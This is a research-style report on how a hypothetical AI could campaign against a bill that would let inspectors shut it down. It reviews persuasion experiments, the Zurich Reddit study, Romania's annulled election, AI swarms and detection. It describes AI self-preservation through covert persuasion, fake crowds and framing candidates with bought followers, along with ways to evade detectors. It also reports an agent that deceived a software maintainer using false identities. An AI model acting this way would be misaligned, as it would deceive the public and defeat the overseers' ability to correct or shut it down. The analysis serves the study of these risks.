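The effects had mostly faded when the researchers questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1, the earlier conversation no longer detectably affected how much they gave.

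These exchanges were all in writing, between strangers who had signed up to take part. Experienced politicians and negotiators might be more persuasive than debaters, and so might a friend or anyone who can meet the voter in person.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier British study, compared 19 AI models with one another rather than with people. It covered 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses. A conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Telling models to use facts and evidence raised their average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Giving them information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point, although many people had expected personalization to be the main danger.

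The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims with an AI fact-checker, whose ratings they compared with those of professionals. The fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to rely on information, for example, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would have an effect of 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

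Chatbots seem to persuade people less about candidates than about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that remained a month later. The same team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effects in Massachusetts exceeded 10 points, perhaps because few people already had firm views on it. A technical bill about inspecting AI systems is probably more like the drug proposal than a presidential race.

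The election experiments compared people who had talked with chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so they can't show whether a human campaigner would have done as well. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers measured stated preferences, not votes. Vargiu and Nai add that in a real campaign people hear many competing messages and can ignore a chatbot.

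### From opinions to actions

Changing what people think and getting them to act appear to be different skills. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions, which required visiting a separate website and giving a name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

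Across the 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a version changed attitudes and how much it increased petition signing. Supplying facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change attitudes, but it raised signing the least of the eight methods, though still by 16 percentage points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

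The AI could use both skills against the bill. It could give undecided voters facts about jobs, which might move the polls, and ask people who already dislike the bill to write to their representatives. The second task looks easier, because it doesn't require changing anyone's mind. But signing a petition takes only a minute or two, and nobody has shown that a chatbot can get people to do something more demanding, such as leaving a party.

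### Why a large effect in a conversation need not move a country

Suppose an AI's conversations have an effect of 10 points, it reaches 5% of voters, and 40% of the effect is left when the vote comes. The shift in average opinion is

10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.2 points.

The 40% figure is roughly what the 2025 British project found for GPT-4o after a month. If the vote came ten months after the conversations and only 15% of the effect remained, the shift would be less than 0.1 points. The AI would therefore do better to talk to voters in the last few weeks before the party leaders decide.

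Reaching 5% of voters would also be difficult. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), American researchers advertised on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk with a political chatbot. The advertisement reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. At that rate, fewer than 1% of a country's voters would do so even if all of them saw the advertisement.

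Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison depends heavily on their assumption that chatbots keep their full effect outside the laboratory while advertisements keep only 1% of theirs, which was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than a chatbot.

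The bill's supporters can also campaign. If they reach as many voters with an equally good AI, the two campaigns should roughly cancel out. The AI's advantage therefore depends on the supporters having no comparable system, or on nobody noticing its campaign.

### Where a small shift is enough

A shift of 0.2 points on an opinion scale doesn't translate directly into votes, since a voter who moves from 20 to 30 is still opposed. But if a candidate's share of the vote changed by 0.2 percentage points, that would be 100 votes in a district where 50,000 people vote. If those 100 people switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two would change by 200. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which decided the presidency.

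An AI could also try to persuade legislators directly. If three members of a committee are undecided about the bill, it needs to talk to only three people instead of reaching large numbers of voters. The experiments provide little evidence of how well this would work, because legislators hear from skilled advocates every week, have advisers and answer to a party. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

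The calculation doesn't apply to an assistant that hundreds of millions of people already consult, because it doesn't have to recruit anyone and can return to a subject whenever its users come back. Suppose half of all voters use one assistant, and once a month it shifts each of them by 2 points on some question, with 40% of that shift remaining a month later. If the effects add up, the total shift among users, measured just after each conversation, approaches 2 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 3.3 points, or about 1.7 points across all voters. That is eight times the shift in the first example, although each conversation has only a fifth of the effect.

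Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations add up in this way. People might stop listening, or a second conversation might only restore the effect of the first. Researchers could also detect a consistent slant in an assistant by asking it the same political question thousands of times. The investment system in the bill case has no existing audience of voters, so it would have to recruit them one by one or influence an assistant they already use.

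### Attachment to a model

People who have grown fond of an AI may also act in ways that benefit it. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app, where many people had used it for more than a year. Users protested on social media, and some said they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that could have meant several hundred thousand people. Many of them protested again, but the company removed the model on 13 February.

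Nobody has shown that GPT-4o had a strategy for staying in service. Its users organised the protests themselves. A simpler explanation for its warmth is that AI companies train chatbots partly on which answers users like, and people like agreement and praise. OpenAI had already withdrawn one update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people too much.

The protests show that a model can gain defenders without seeking them. An AI that did want to avoid being switched off could try to gain them deliberately, and inspectors who shut it down would then be acting against the wishes of voters. But OpenAI did not give in to the protests the second time, when few people still used the model and the company had newer ones to offer them.

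Companion chatbots, which companies design for long personal relationships, may have more influence than a stranger in an experiment, but none of the experiments described here tested a persuader whom people had known and trusted for months. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot that had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. According to its developers, its sessions averaged 23 exchanges, compared with nine in a text conversation between people. Burtell and Woodside imagine a user's virtual partner asking what they thought of last night's election debate and then casting doubt on one of the candidates.

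### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. In text conversations with strangers, AI is now more persuasive than the best people tested so far. People disagree about how much more persuasive it can become.

Several results suggest that the gains will be limited. The 2025 British project found that a model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that trend continued, a further 10 points would take about two million times as much computing power. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British researchers did find an advantage for conversation,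 but also found little benefit from tailoring.

If the AI persuades better than people do because it writes more than a person could type, human reading speed may soon stop it from gaining much more that way. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs over a minute to read one of the AI's 294-word replies. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, and a reader can't take in many times that number.

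The ceiling may not be low, because the methods so far have been crude. An update to GPT-4o that left its size unchanged made it 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained an AI to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade best. Using it to pick the replies of a small, freely available model raised that model's effect from about 6 points to 9. A superhuman AI might find methods that no researcher has thought to test.

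The experiments make it unlikely that an AI could talk most people out of firmly held views in a quarter of an hour, at least by the methods tried so far. That limit may be less important than it seems, because an AI doesn't have to persuade people in a single conversation. It could persuade a voter's friends, wait for a week when layoffs are in the news, or pay for research that gives honest people new arguments. The experiments don't establish a limit on how much these approaches could change public opinion.

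### Whether AI helps truth as much as falsehood

If true claims were much more persuasive than false ones, persuasive AI systems might make a society better informed. The evidence that they are is mixed. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that a chatbot can lead people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, people could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied.

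Lying doesn't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When the British researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. David Rand, who worked on both the British and the election experiments, said in the *Science News* article "Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters" that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A chatbot that has to make many claims probably runs out of good ones and starts using bad ones.

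Truth had some advantages in the conspiracy experiments. Debunking produced large changes of belief more often than promotion did, and later corrections could undo the effects of promotion. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracy theories. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of conversation to theories that are still developing, when there are fewer established facts to cite.

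The instruction to be accurate worked because few accurate facts support a conspiracy theory. But many accurate facts count against the bill, including the drafting error and some of the likely job losses. An AI that told voters only true things could therefore be nearly as persuasive as one that lied.

### Remedies

Burtell and Woodside surveyed the possible remedies in 2023, before any of these experiments, and concluded that none would be airtight. A ban on persuasive AI would have to cover a large part of all AI, because almost anything can persuade. They give the example of the Thai government, which supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope of improving opinions of Thailand. Governments could instead restrict the most persuasive systems to a few trusted organisations, but countries would disagree about whom to trust. The later result with the small model suggests that such a restriction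 would be even harder to enforce, since anyone can download a model like that and train it to persuade.

Burtell and Woodside also considered requiring AI systems to identify themselves, a rule the European Union has since written into its AI Act. They warned that people might be persuaded anyway. Experiments by Chen and colleagues support this, as their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it told participants that it was human or an AI. Labels might still help a newspaper or regulator notice how many of the participants in a debate are AIs.

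Another option is to require AI to be truthful, perhaps with a second AI that warns readers about false claims. Readers are bad at spotting such claims, so the warnings could help against a campaign that relies on them, but they would do little against a campaign that sticks to the truth. Advertising law has a similar gap, because American regulators ignore obvious exaggeration, such as "this is the best product ever", on the assumption that customers will discount it. Burtell and Woodside point out that people may take the same words seriously when they come from an assistant they trust.

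The experiment with slower, shorter replies suggests that limiting how much an AI may write in a political conversation would reduce its influence. The restriction cut the AI's effect by about 4 points, and it would apply to true and false claims alike. But the AI would still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and it could hold a million such conversations at once. Platforms would also have to know which of their users were AI systems before they could enforce the limit.

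## Whether media, platforms and election authorities would expose a covert campaign

To expose a covert campaign, somebody has to notice that apparently independent posts or articles are coordinated, identify who is behind them, publish the finding, and be believed.

No single group is well placed to do all of this. Staff at a platform such as TikTok or Reddit can see which accounts share a device or a payment card, while outside researchers usually see only the public posts. Intelligence services can intercept messages and follow money across borders, but they dislike publishing their findings because doing so may reveal how they got them. Reporters can publish within hours and are good at getting insiders to talk, but they can't force anyone to hand over records. Election authorities can demand a candidate's accounts, but they might have no role in the bill case because nobody is standing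 for office.

### The Zurich accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. According to the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), AI models wrote 16 possible replies to a post, another AI picked the best one, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. The reply went up after a random delay of around 15 minutes, which hid how fast the AI could write.

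The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783 comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments in an archive that moderators later released, and found that the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own in 43% of them. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of these personas, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

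Nobody caught the researchers. Their draft says that users "never raised concerns" that an AI might have written the comments. The researchers disclosed the experiment to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Reddit's top lawyer said the company hadn't known about the experiment while it was running, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

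Reddit's spam filters may have done better than its staff at countering the campaign. According to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, the researchers said the filters had hidden 21 of their 34 accounts, though this is a forum repost and so a weak source. If that is right, the filters limited the campaign without alerting anyone to it.

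The campaign was small, and it suited a forum that exists so that strangers can argue with each other. Its 34 accounts posted 1,783 comments over four months, so each account posted about once every two or three days, much like an ordinary member. A campaign large enough to move a national poll would leave many more traces. However, the AI in the bill case has no human researchers who intend to confess, as this campaign did.

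### Romania's annulled election

Romanian institutions acted quickly against a suspected covert campaign. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had polled around 3% two weeks earlier and had not taken part in any televised debates. Videos promoting him had drawn millions of views on TikTok, but he declared no campaign spending.

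Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) reports that Romania's Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December after a partial recount. Two days later the president declassified intelligence documents about the campaign. On the evening of 5 December the court said it would not examine new complaints until after the second round. The next day it annulled the entire election on its own initiative, 12 days after the first vote and while Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round.

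OSW's *Romania* (2024), an analysis from a Polish research institute, reports that the documents described a businessman spending about €1 million promoting Georgescu on TikTok and pointed indirectly to Russia. The authorities barred Georgescu from standing when Romania reran the election in May 2025, and Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won.

Some of the later evidence supports the court. In 2025, TikTok reported finding 27,217 accounts that operated through a seller of fake engagement and tried to promote Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). Romania's prosecutor general concluded the same year that Russian disinformation had influenced the election.

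Other evidence has weakened the original case. The declassified documents compared one TikTok campaign to a Russian operation, but journalists later reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for it. Gândul's *Ce conține raportul despre anularea alegerilor prezentat de AUR* relays this from a report that AUR presented in November 2026. AUR also objects that the intelligence services gave no source for their figure of 25,000 accounts behind Georgescu, and that TikTok said it had received no evidence of them. AUR has an interest in the matter, and Adevărul's *Ce conține raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor și ce arată documentele oficiale* notes that the report carries the letterhead of a parliamentary committee that never voted on it. Even so, the point about the Liberals' campaign suggests that the services may have mistaken a domestic party's advertising for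 a foreign attack.

President Dan's office has since conceded part of the criticism. Mediafax's *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report* quotes the office as saying that the court's evidence was "incomplete at the time of the ruling" because there had been too little time to verify it. The office maintains that later checks confirmed the court's reasons, which it lists as opaque use of social media algorithms, unlabelled advertising and false campaign accounts. It also says the ruling never depended on foreign interference.

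That defence shows how an institution can act before it knows who ran a campaign. If a candidate declares no spending and somebody has clearly spent money on his behalf, a court can act on the breach without first establishing whether Russia was involved. A court would have no such breach to act on in the honest version of the campaign against the bill, because the policy institute can publish accurate accounts and label its advertisements.

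The annulment still faces serious legal objections. Romanian law let the court annul an election if fraud had changed which candidates reached the second round, but the court relied instead on its general duty to oversee elections. It heard no arguments from the candidate, and nobody measured how many votes the TikTok videos had changed. Dan's office replies that a court doesn't need to measure this, and points to the candidate's jump from 3% in the polls to 23% of the vote. But polls can be wrong for other reasons, and persuasion experiments suggest that videos alone would have a far smaller effect.

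The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, published principles for annulling elections in January 2025 without judging the Romanian case. According to Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*, the Romanian ruling breached most of them. The European Court of Human Rights found Georgescu's complaint inadmissible, so it didn't rule on whether the annulment was right.

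Almost two years later, Dan still hasn't published the detailed account he promised during his campaign. Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania’s Annulled Election* doubts that evidence of Russian interference would restore trust now. In July 2026, after more than 600 complaints, prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into the annulment itself. Marica (2026) stresses in *Romanian General Prosecutor’s Office confirms in rem investigation* that the investigation names no suspects.

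A superhuman AI could exploit a court that is willing to annul elections on incomplete evidence. Before the rerun, the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, found clear signs of artificial amplification for three candidates, including Dan himself (EDMO, 2025). Such signs don't reveal who bought the fake followers. If they were enough to annul a result, an AI that wanted to keep a candidate out of office could buy fake followers for that candidate and wait for them to be detected.

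### Swarms that imitate a crowd

People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. In a policy article for *Science*, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that AI could exploit this with "swarms" of accounts. They define a swarm as accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms. Ten thousand such accounts could make a minority view look like common sense in many communities at once.

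*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from ordinary botnets and from human campaigns that use AI to write their posts. The Zurich accounts were not a swarm by that standard, because researchers chose the task and approved every comment.

Schroeder and colleagues say that the harms they describe may not happen. They document components, such as AI-made news sites and agents that can plan together, but no case of a complete swarm changing a country's politics. They also note that Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its posts. They attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, limits that AI would remove. But making posts cheaper would not by itself get them to the other 99%. A swarm would have to gain acceptance in communities that had no interest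 in the earlier accounts.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to catch swarms by looking for coordination rather than false statements, which spares platforms from deciding what is true. Their detectors would run continuously, with public audits, and search for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents called Moltbook, shows that the approach can work. It traced four accounts, which together had written 131,399 comments, to a single human controller. The accounts commented on the same posts in rapid succession tens of thousands of times. Their wording was more varied than that of typical accounts, so a search for copied text would have missed them.

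Whoever ran those accounts made little effort to hide them, since they produced nearly a third of all comments on the site. The Zurich researchers already used random delays, and a superhuman AI would presumably vary its timing much more. Reading the posts may not expose a campaign either. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people judged whether whole online discussions were real or AI-generated. Their accuracy rose with the length of the discussion up to eight comments, then fell. Many gave excessive politeness and a lack of slang as signs of AI, but an AI can easily be told to use slang and swear.

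Real grassroots movements also complicate detection, because they are coordinated too. If a farmers' union asks its members to write to parliament, thousands of similar messages arrive on the same day. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to copy this pattern. They describe the aim of detection as making manipulation harder rather than preventing it.

An AI agent has already tried to influence someone covertly, though on a much smaller scale. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed a case from a test of agents' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* says that one agent created false identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but the institute had switched off some of the models'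 safeguards, and it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

The maintainer could stop the agent without knowing who was behind the accounts, because the code needed approval and somebody could inspect it. Voters and ministers who hear from invented citizens are in a weaker position. They can read the bill to check a claim about clause 14, but that won't tell them whether 5,000 people are really worried about it.

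### False alarms and the denial of true evidence

Tools for spotting AI-written text have become much better at it than human readers. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose AI models whether a person or an AI had written each of about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human-written ones. It also flagged 0.5% of the news articles that were newer than the model and that a commercial detector had classified as human-written, though some of those it flagged may have been AI-written.

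The difference between those two error rates matters when AI text is rare. Suppose a platform has a million human comments and 1,000 comments from a covert AI. A detector that catches 97% of the AI's comments finds 970. If it also flags 0.01% of the human comments, that adds 100 false positives, and about 91% of the flagged comments are the AI's. If it flags 0.5%, that adds 5,000, and only about 16% are the AI's. Short comments would probably be harder to judge than these documents, which averaged 751 words.

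Correctly identifying a letter as AI-written shows little about the sender's motive. Many people use AI to tidy up a letter to their representative, and a platform that removed every such letter would silence real voters. In a dispute over the bill, its supporters might dismiss all opposition as the work of bots. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people could use such false accusations to discredit opponents, and that some manipulators might welcome exposure because it spreads distrust.

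Distrust also helps people who have something to hide, because they can dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron have called this advantage the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd meeting Kamala Harris at an airport was AI-generated, although thousands of people had been there. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such denials on more than 15,000 Americans. They found that a politician who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but generally not when it was a video. They ran these experiments before convincing AI video was common, so false denials of video evidence may work better now.

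In the bill case, this could matter more to the AI than any forgery. The best proof of its campaign would be a log of its actions, a text file that anyone could fake. If a newspaper published the log, the company's directors would sincerely deny having run a campaign, and the economists would sincerely deny having worked for an AI. Readers who disliked the bill would have good reasons to believe them.

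### Defences against a campaign that tells the truth

Several defences would work well against the dishonest version of the campaign. For example, camera makers and software companies can attach a cryptographic signature to a picture or document, recording where it came from and whether anyone has edited it. If these signatures were widely used, they would help people dismiss fakes like the false picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. But the honest version of the campaign uses genuine documents, and a signature would only confirm that they are genuine.

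Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to a distinct human being, ideally without revealing who that person is. Requiring it would make fake crowds harder to create. Schroeder and colleagues favour stronger identity signals but list their drawbacks: millions of people lack identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, thieves can take over verified accounts, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. People might also rent out their credentials. These signals would not affect the honest campaign, because its public supporters are real economists and voters.

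A newspaper could refuse to rely on any source its reporters haven't met in person. That would exclude most invented experts, since an AI can't meet a reporter in person. It wouldn't keep the drafting error in clause 14 out of the paper, because a reporter can confirm the error by reading the bill and doesn't need to know who spotted it. The rule would also exclude whistleblowers who are afraid to meet a reporter, and they may be the people best placed to expose the company's system.

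AI tools also make it harder for those whistleblowers to stay anonymous. Desai and colleagues found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 could name the author of 55% of about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous conference reviews. The risk is greatest for people who have written a lot online. A company could give a leaked memo to such a model and ask who wrote it. An employee might have an AI rewrite the memo first, but that only partly hides the author, and the newspaper's detector might then mark the memo as fake.

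The same tools, used well, could help reporters find a campaign. A tool could compare the institute's articles, the share sales and the parliamentary timetable in an afternoon. Fable 5.2 also correctly identified the developer for nearly every text written by a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but for only 35% of texts from eight other developers. Even if a reporter knows that one of OpenAI's models helped write an article, any of millions of customers might have used it. In the honest campaign, the AI admits to being an AI when asked, so a reporter needs to discover whose aims it serves, which can't be determined from its writing style.

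Rival outlets offer more protection against selected facts. If one newspaper prints the drafting error and a forecast of job losses, a competitor that supports the bill has good reason to report that parliament can fix the error in one line and that other forecasts are milder. The competitor's report supplies the facts the AI left out, even if nobody knows an AI was involved. This works less well when few people read both papers, or when only an expert would think to look for the missing facts. An AI could also give each outlet a different true story suited to its readers, so that no outlet has a rival's mistake to correct.

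Reporters also routinely ask who pays for a policy institute. Even if every fact in the honest campaign were right, its funding would still be a sensational story, because voters would learn that the money came from a system the bill would let inspectors switch off. Reporters could trace the money from the institute to the consultancy, and then to an investment company with ordinary directors. To go further, they would need the system's internal records and someone able to interpret them. The company can refuse to hand over the records, but a court or a parliamentary committee might be able to compel it to.

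## When public outrage leads governments to act

Suppose a court makes the company hand over its records, and a newspaper reports that an AI paid for the campaign against the bill. Many readers would be angry, and ministers would promise to act. For half a century, political scientists have studied when public anger leads to new laws, often by looking at oil spills and nuclear accidents.

### Sudden events and short opportunities

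In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon observed that officials usually need a push before they pay attention to a problem, such as a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2018) argues that this idea was too broad. Since 1997 he has defined a "focusing event" more narrowly, as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and hurts a particular place or group. The public must also learn of it at about the same time as officials do. After a spill on the evening news, for example, critics may speak before the company has an explanation ready, which it could have prepared for a defect it discovered privately.

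In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland found that most focusing events, such as major accidents, change which issues dominate the agenda. Interest groups then try to widen the issue or contain it. Whether a law follows depends on the event and the politics around it. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled at least 10 million gallons of oil. Congress had failed for 14 years to agree on an oil spill law, and in Birkland's account outrage at the visible damage ended the deadlock. The resulting Oil Pollution Act of 1990 phased in double hulls for tankers, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023). The 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already polarised.

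Kingdon's own theory is mainly about timing. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that he divided policymaking into three "streams": problems, policies and politics. When people notice a problem, specialists have a proposal ready and the political mood is favourable, a brief "policy window" opens. Kingdon would therefore expect a disaster to change the law only if somebody has already worked out how the law should change. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone can use them.

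The three-streams theory is easier to apply to past laws than to future ones, because anyone who defines its terms loosely enough can find three streams behind any law that passed. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars use the theory's metaphors superficially.

### How attention fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who expect a quick solution. Next, people realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. Interest declines as people get discouraged or bored and another issue takes over. After that, the problem gets only occasional attention,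 though any agencies the government created in the meantime usually survive.

Downs thought public concern was most likely to fade for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves. An AI that trades, publishes and persuades would fit this description well. Few people could point to anything they had lost, while millions might rely on services that the government would have to interrupt. Downs's theory therefore predicts that anger about the campaign would fade once voters learned what they would lose if the government switched off such systems.

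Peters and Hogwood tested part of the theory in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). They counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal body. In most policy areas, this activity clearly peaked in one decade and then declined, but not to its earlier level. Across five areas, it was on average 66% higher after the peak than before.

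That figure is rough. The data for the 1930s cover less than seven years, and one of the five areas is education, which the researchers' table shows peaking in the 1970s, too late for a comparison. Creating an agency also doesn't make it effective. Still, an agency's staff keep working after voters have lost interest, so a brief period of public anger that leads to a new agency can have effects for decades.

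### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom had shortened or missing limbs. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell the drug in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Only about 17 American children are known to have been harmed, some of them by samples Merrell had already given doctors.

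Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mostly its prices, and by the summer of 1962 his bill was in trouble. On 15 July the Washington Post put Kelsey's story on its front page, and the press soon carried pictures of affected children. President Kennedy signed a strengthened version of the bill on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

Before 1962, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA didn't object within a fixed period. The law passed that year required the FDA's approval. It also required companies to show in controlled studies that a drug worked, which they still have to do. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so a test of effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. That requirement came from Kefauver's investigation, and Congress adopted it in 1962 because he had a bill ready. Congress dropped his plan to lower prices by weakening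 drug patents.

### COVID-19 and laboratory safety

The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have without the Covid-19 pandemic. Nobody has established whether the virus reached people from animals or from a laboratory in Wuhan. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and about "gain-of-function" research, some of which makes viruses deadlier or more contagious. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website, that even a remote chance that such work had killed millions should have been enough to ban the riskiest of it.

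No such ban followed. AI Impacts found no significant change in policy by the end of 2023. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, but three months later Yudkowsky and Soares described the research as continuing "largely unfettered" worldwide.

Smaller events had led to stronger action than COVID-19 did, so the size of the disaster can't explain the weak response. In October 2014 the American government paused funding for some gain-of-function research after federal laboratories made a series of mistakes that infected nobody. The laboratories were clearly responsible for those mistakes. The cause of COVID-19 was uncertain, and the question of whether the virus had leaked from a laboratory soon divided people along party lines, so they didn't agree on which problem a new law should solve.

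### September 11 and the invasion of Iraq

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda, a terrorist group based in Afghanistan, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. American forces attacked Afghanistan the next month. In October 2002 Congress authorised the use of force against Iraq, and the United States invaded in March 2003. Iraq had not taken part in the attacks, and the invaders found none of the stockpiles of banned weapons that the US government had warned about.

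Some of President Bush's senior officials had wanted to remove Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, since the 1990s. Before the September 11 attacks they were one faction among several, and Bush had campaigned for a "humble" foreign policy. The attacks made their warnings about hostile states more persuasive, even though a terrorist group had carried them out, not a state. In a Washington Post poll in the summer of 2003, 69% of Americans thought it likely that Saddam had been personally involved in the attacks.

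After the thalidomide disaster in 1962 and the September 11 attacks in 2001, officials responded with plans that already existed. The plan for a new drug law fitted the problem reasonably well, but the plan for war in Iraq did not. An AI disaster could likewise strengthen people who want to restrain AI, or people who want their own country to build it faster than its rivals.

### Eight conditions for an AI warning shot

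Researchers who favour halting the development of superintelligence published a framework in 2026 for judging which AI disasters would lead to effective action. A warning shot, meaning a limited AI-caused harm that could prompt action before a far worse one, has to meet eight conditions:

1. Likely: the event could plausibly happen.
2. Timely: it happens while governments can still prevent something worse.
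3. Visceral: people feel its effects or are shocked by them.
4. Sudden: it happens quickly enough that people don't get used to it.
5. Unexpected: it surprises people enough to change their beliefs.
6. Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
7. Backlash: it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more.
8. Response available: a workable policy already exists, with people to argue for it.

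The researchers graded several kinds of disaster as pass, uncertain or fail. They left out the eighth condition because it depends mostly on preparation, not on the event.

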